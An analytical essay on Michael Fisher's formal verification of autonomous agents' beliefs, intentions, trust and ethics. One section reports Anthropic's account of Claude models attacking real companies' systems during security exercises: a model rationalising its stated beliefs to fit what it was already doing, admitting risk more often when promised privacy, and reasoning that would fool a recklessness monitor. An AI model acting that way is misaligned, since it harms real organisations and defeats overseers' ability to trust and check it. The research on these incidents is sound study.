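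All 18 models scored above zero, with gains from 11 to 37 per cent. The explanations raised raw accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. So the stated reasons contained information about how the models decide, but most of the errors remained. Some of those errors were unavoidable because models do not always answer the same question the same way. For one model the team examined closely, this randomness limited the possible gain to 78 per cent, and the actual gain was 36 per cent.

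Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the team swapped the men and the women, it steered into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes worked nearly as well. For the best models in each family, gains fell from 30–36 per cent to 28–33 per cent. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but it is small, and an outsider's explanation provided most of the benefit.

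Larger models may explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. Each doubling in model size came with a 12-point rise in success. Mayne and colleagues, however, found no clear trend with size among the proprietary models they tested.

Averages are the wrong kind of evidence for Fisher's purposes. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. They also tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

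### False belief and recklessness in the Claude incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It described four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Fisher did not apply his ideas to these incidents, but it is clearly relevant to ask, as he would have engineers do, whether the models acted on a false belief or chose to do something they knew could cause harm.

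In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. By then it had studied three of the incidents in depth, each involving a different model, and the reason for the attack differed between them.

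Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its false belief about permission did affect its choice. The model was reckless because it almost never questioned this assumption before attacking a system it believed was real.

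An internal research model did spend a long time testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. When it later realised its mistake, it stopped attacking at once, as one would expect if the false belief had been its reason for acting. But in most of Anthropic's reruns the model carried on attacking, so the company thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

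The case of Claude Mythos 5 is the most troubling. It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic showed that evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for about 1 per cent of them.

Anthropic also reran the incident from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. Its actions hardly changed, and it went outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs with or without these signs. The model abandoned its original route in every run only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for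 a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs.

If Mythos 5 had acted because it believed everything was simulated, serious doubt about that belief should have made it more cautious. In answer to follow-up questions, it sometimes conceded some chance of real harm. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. A rational agent chooses its actions based on its beliefs, but the model seems to have adjusted its stated beliefs to suit what it was already doing.

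Fisher's central property would not have ruled this out. It forbids an agent to intend something that it believes *will* lead to harm, and an agent that sees only a 5 per cent chance of harm does not believe that. The 2013 article distinguishes innocent mistakes from knowing choices, and recklessness lies between the two. The article proposed a stronger property as future work, under which an agent never chooses an action it believes more likely to end badly than its other options. Mythos 5 could have stopped, so continuing at a 5 per cent risk would have violated this stronger property.

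Applying either rule to Claude requires knowing what it believes, and a language model has no list of beliefs to consult. Anthropic had to infer them from the model's written reasoning, its answers to questions, its behaviour in reruns and measurements of its internal activity. The answers depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of replies, but in 27 per cent when Anthropic promised to keep its reply private. Its written reasoning would also have caused one of Anthropic's new automated monitors for reckless behaviour to fail, by leading it to treat the environment as simulated.

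A rational agent could have made the same initial mistake. If its operators had told it that everything it could reach was simulated, and its plans included no check, it would have acted on that false belief, just as Rakow's car acts on its faulty sensor. But investigators could have learned from its log which belief it acted on and where that belief came from.

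## Trust, responsibility and who sets the rules

Fisher thinks that access to a machine's reasons can give people grounds to trust it before anything goes wrong and help investigators afterwards. In his 2019 talk, he called trust "complex and subjective" and divided trustworthiness into at least two parts. Reliability means that the robot works dependably and predictably, and "beneficiality" means that it is trying to help people, not harm them. He expects formal verification to raise confidence in both, especially beneficiality, because verification exposes what the system intends.

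In his 2014 article, Fisher observed that we judge other people by whether they have lied before or tend to make mistakes, but that they may still deceive us. Engineers can analyse the software that makes a robot's high-level decisions in a way that nobody can analyse a brain. He concluded that robots may in some ways be more trustworthy than people.

The comparison leaves out much of what people know about one another. Passengers have never met the pilot, but they know the pilot wants to survive the flight. In their 2020 framework for certifying autonomous systems, Fisher and colleagues list self-preservation and common sense among the human traits that regulators take for granted when they license people, and that engineers would have to consider explicitly for software. For example, no rule requires pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice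 losing one. Inspection also works only on programs that engineers can read, which is why Fisher objects to learned decision-makers. Passengers cannot inspect the software themselves, so they have to trust the people who did.

### A robot that tries to help

Fisher's example of beneficiality is the Care-O-bot, a robot assistant for elderly or incapacitated people at home. Engineers can verify the high-level rules that it uses to decide what to do. They could potentially prove, he said, that it will always try to wake the person when it believes there is a fire. In the notation used earlier for the satellite, one could write this as

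$$\Box(B\,\text{fire} \Rightarrow \Diamond I\,\text{wake})$$

The proof would rule out the robot carrying on cleaning the kitchen after it has detected the fire. The robot might still fail to detect the fire or to wake a heavy sleeper.

One property captures very little of what it means to be helpful, though. A robot that tried to wake the person every ten minutes all night would satisfy the formula whether or not there was a fire. Engineers would need another property to forbid needless waking, and more for medicine, meals and visitors, so somebody has to write a list of what "trying to help" means.

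The list also depends on whom the robot is supposed to help. In *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (2025), Araiza-Illan, Baum, Fisher and colleagues point out that factory owners and assembly workers may disagree sharply about whether an industrial robot works in their interests. The same could happen at home, where a patient may be furious that a robot tells the family about every missed pill, even if the family is pleased to know.

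### Accidental and deliberate harm

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster ask whether a robot that knowingly causes danger is worse than one that causes the same danger by accident. They think the difference can matter, especially to the public, because few safeguards can protect people from a "vindictive" robot. Their method can separate the two cases. They call an agent "innocent" if it caused the danger only because its beliefs were not accurate enough, but not if it knew about the danger and went ahead anyway.

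An agent's designers can be at fault even when the agent is innocent, because they decide what it is able to know. Suppose a company saves money by leaving the rear sensor off a delivery robot, and the robot reverses into a child. The agent is innocent in this sense because it never believed that anyone was behind it, but the company should have foreseen the accident. Like the office robot with no concept of a wet floor, the delivery robot would satisfy the central property. A separate check on the accuracy of its beliefs might also miss the negligence, because it had no belief about the child, true or false.

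The child's injury is the same either way, but investigators can use the distinction to decide whether to start with the sensors or with the agent's plans and goals.

Breaking a rule deliberately is not always worse than breaking it by mistake. In a 2020 paper, Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. Many people would more readily excuse the second car, even though it breaks the limit knowingly. According to the paper, however, German law at the time did not allow drivers to exceed the limit even in life-threatening situations.

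### Whether proofs produce trust

In *The Trust-Safety Divide*, a 2025 position paper from the University of Southampton, Salehi Fathabadi argues that proofs of safety consistently fail to make people trust robots because hardly anyone outside the field can read them. In her example, engineers have proved that a train-control system will never cause a collision under specified track conditions. Train operators who cannot understand its decisions may still override it by hand, which makes the railway less safe.

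Her claim is plausible, but her evidence for it is weak. The example is hypothetical, and she reports no experiment comparing people's trust in verified and unverified robots. She cites surveys in which only 44 per cent of people felt comfortable with businesses using AI and 91 per cent of organisations doubted that they were ready to use it safely, but neither figure concerns formally verified robots.

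Fisher's "why" button partly answers this by giving users an explanation in ordinary words. Salehi Fathabadi wants engineers to go further and verify trust as well as safety. She proposes that an action is trustworthy if it is safe in its context, predictable for the task and explainable to someone with the user's expertise. She notes that people's trust depends on perceived benevolence as well as competence and integrity, but her definition leaves out whether the robot is trying to help. Fisher's beneficiality would fill that gap.

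More trust is not always better. Araiza-Illan and colleagues warn that people may trust robots too much, and one of their examples shows how a simple accuracy figure could mislead them. Imagine two systems that tell a vehicle where it is. One works well 99 per cent of the time but cannot tell when it is wrong, so the vehicle unknowingly relies on a bad position 1 per cent of the time. The other works well only 90 per cent of the time but recognises 99 per cent of its failures. Its rate of hidden errors is

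$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

or 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the first system's. The less accurate system is safer, provided that the vehicle can do something sensible, such as stop, during the 9.9 per cent of the time when it knows it is lost.

### Responsibility in the design

Fisher uses "responsibility" in a narrower sense than blame when he discusses a robot's design. In the 2019 talk he argued that, as systems become more autonomous, designers must be clear about where the key decisions happen, which human or agent is responsible for each one, and how they share that responsibility. The decision-making components should have explicit areas of responsibility and explicit mechanisms for changing them. This matters most where people and software share control, which is how he described the present state of robotics.

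For a car that drives itself on the motorway and hands control back at the exit, a design following Fisher's scheme would show that the agent chooses the lane until the driver accepts control. It would also show what the agent does if the driver doesn't respond. Investigators could then establish whose job it was to steer at any moment.

If a car hands control to its driver two seconds before a crash, the driver has the job of steering but may not be to blame, because people need time to understand a situation before they can take control of it. The fault might lie with whoever designed the handover. Legal liability is a separate question, and the answer may depend on the country. Fisher and colleagues expressly left the legal responsibilities of designers, producers, owners and operators out of their 2020 framework.

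The 2025 roadmap is clearer about moral responsibility. Araiza-Illan and colleagues hold that responsible robotics is about the responsibility of humans, not machines. A robot may directly and physically cause an injury, but they are concerned with the people who are morally responsible for how it behaves. Besides the agent's design, the duties they list cover professional conduct, legal compliance and effects on society and the environment.

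Araiza-Illan and colleagues define accountability as the capacity to trace decisions, actions and changes back to specific actors. They follow it through five phases: design and manufacture, preparation for deployment, updates, operation and maintenance. Updates complicate Fisher's method because a manufacturer can change how a car drives by sending it new software, and a proof about the old program does not automatically cover the new one. Araiza-Illan and colleagues therefore want designers to decide whether the manufacturer, other companies or users may modify a robot. They also recommend that an independent, accountable organisation verify the prototype.

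The roadmap does not cover the law in any detail. It lists the relation between a robot's agency and causal, legal and moral responsibility among the matters that still need clarifying.

### What to prove

In 2014, Fisher wrote that the main problem was now what to prove rather than how to prove it. On a 2019 slide, he answered the question of where requirements come from with "They don't!" People might ask him to verify that a robot is safe, usable or even nice, but none of these requirements is expressed as a formula.

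Fisher gave two examples in which the obvious rule, that a robot never deliberately harms a human, is too simple. A medical robot may hurt a patient while resuscitating them, and a police robot may have to harm a gunman to protect the public. If "bad" in the central property included any injury, the medical robot could not start chest compressions that it expected to crack a rib.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, gave an agent an ethical policy for ranking its options and verified that it chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe the test case, an unmanned aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its policy treats harm to people as the most serious violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and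 damage to property.

| Landing site | What the landing violates |
|---|---|
| Empty field | Nothing |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field containing people | Do not harm people |

The model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

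Fisher's 2019 talk includes a general property for such agents. Let $V(p)$ be the set of ethical concerns that plan $p$ violates. If the agent chooses $p$, then for every concern $A$ in $V(p)$ and every other available plan $q$,

$$\exists\, C \in V(q) \text{ such that } C \text{ is at least as serious as } A$$

So the agent does something wrong only if every alternative involves a wrong that is equally serious or worse.

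The property alone does not rule out needless harm. Suppose one field contains people and another contains people and animals. An agent that landed in the second field would satisfy the property, because landing in the first would also harm people, but it would harm the animals needlessly. The aircraft's own selection method should prevent this, because it also takes the number of violations into account.

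The ranking is also coarse. It rates the power lines and the empty road equally, although a severed cable might later hurt someone. It doesn't help the police robot either, because somebody gets hurt whichever option the robot takes, and the policy treats both causing and allowing harm as violations. The University of Manchester's *Computational Agent Responsibility*, a page about one of Fisher's later projects, says simple principles such as good and bad are insufficient for high-level autonomous decisions and calls for stronger concepts of responsibility.

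### A house that would not evacuate

Someone has to choose a machine's ethical rules. Dennis and Fisher argue that getting approval from the people affected, a common proposal, is not enough. Their example is a smart-home program that would not evacuate people from a fire in the dark.

The program followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle with roots in Catholic theology for judging actions that have both good and bad consequences. Among other conditions, the doctrine forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lighting uses resources, and "people are safe" a value of +10. The total of +9 favoured evacuation. But in the dark, people needed the lights on to see their way out. Turning on the lights was therefore a bad means to a good end, so the program ruled out the evacuation.

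Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed this, because the description of the house looked straightforward. Their simplified version appears to contain another fault they do not mention. The doctrine, as they state it, also forbids intending a consequence with a negative value, and the house intends the lights to be on. The team behind the original system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a later effect of the lights being on, which would remove it from the chain leading to the evacuation.

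They conclude that engineers should check both that the program applies its ethical theory correctly and that the rules produce the right action in particular scenarios where people know what that action is, such as a house on fire.

### Who writes the rules

According to *Responsible Autonomy*, Fisher said in his 2017 Lancaster lecture that he did not care who wrote the rules, as long as he and his colleagues could verify them. This is a reasonable division of labour, since skill in logic gives nobody special authority over ethics. But the smart home example shows the limits of this division, because the people who programmed the doctrine also changed what it meant in practice. The roadmap that Fisher later co-wrote gives engineers more responsibility, including for ethically sensitive design decisions.

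The attendee who reported the remark doubted that anyone could write rules for everybody, since people have failed to agree on a universal moral code in thousands of years. The attendee wondered whether a car would have to download new rules at the border if Britain, the United States and Saudi Arabia each issued their own, and whether manufacturers might compete by selling different moralities, but did not put these questions to Fisher.

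Engineers could still verify a car if countries had different codes, by checking it against each one. Human drivers already follow local traffic law when they travel. A code that values some groups' lives below others' is a worse problem, because engineers could verify a car against that code too, and the proof would give them no reason to reject the code. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues accepted that national requirements may contradict each other and said that international agreements would be necessary. They also listed agreement on ethical behaviour as an open challenge for regulators. People would need to agree even on which cases are in dispute.

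### What regulators would have to do

The 2020 framework separates three layers of decision-making. Reactions deal with immediate control, as an autopilot does. Rules cover normal operation. Principles apply in unexpected situations, including those where the machine may have to break a rule. For instance, if an unmanned aircraft is going to crash, it should cross a virtual boundary into an unpopulated area rather than come down on a town. Regulators would have to say which rules a machine may break, and for what reasons.

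The specification for an autonomous system would also have to include much that people find obvious. An automated air traffic controller could prevent conflicts between aircraft by grounding every flight, so its specification has to state how much traffic it must handle. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the way examiners license people for the same job, but the tests would have to change. A written exam works for people because their limited memory forces them to reason about the subject. Software could memorise all the answers and still be unable to apply them, so regulators would need to test it in realistic scenarios or verify its behaviour formally.

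In *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, which draws on work with the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) ask policymakers and regulators to legislate and enforce minimum standards of transparency and verification. They argue that autonomous software creates many of the same problems in every sector, so regulators should tackle them together. They also want developers to assess ethical hazards, such as threats to privacy and equality, at the start of a project, because these become extremely difficult to correct later.

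They accept that strong mathematical analysis may be impossible for low-level decisions such as classifying images, but they consider both transparency and strong verification essential for high-level choices. A regulator that adopted this standard would in effect bar a neural network from making the high-level choices in a nuclear plant until someone could strongly verify it, however well it had performed in tests.
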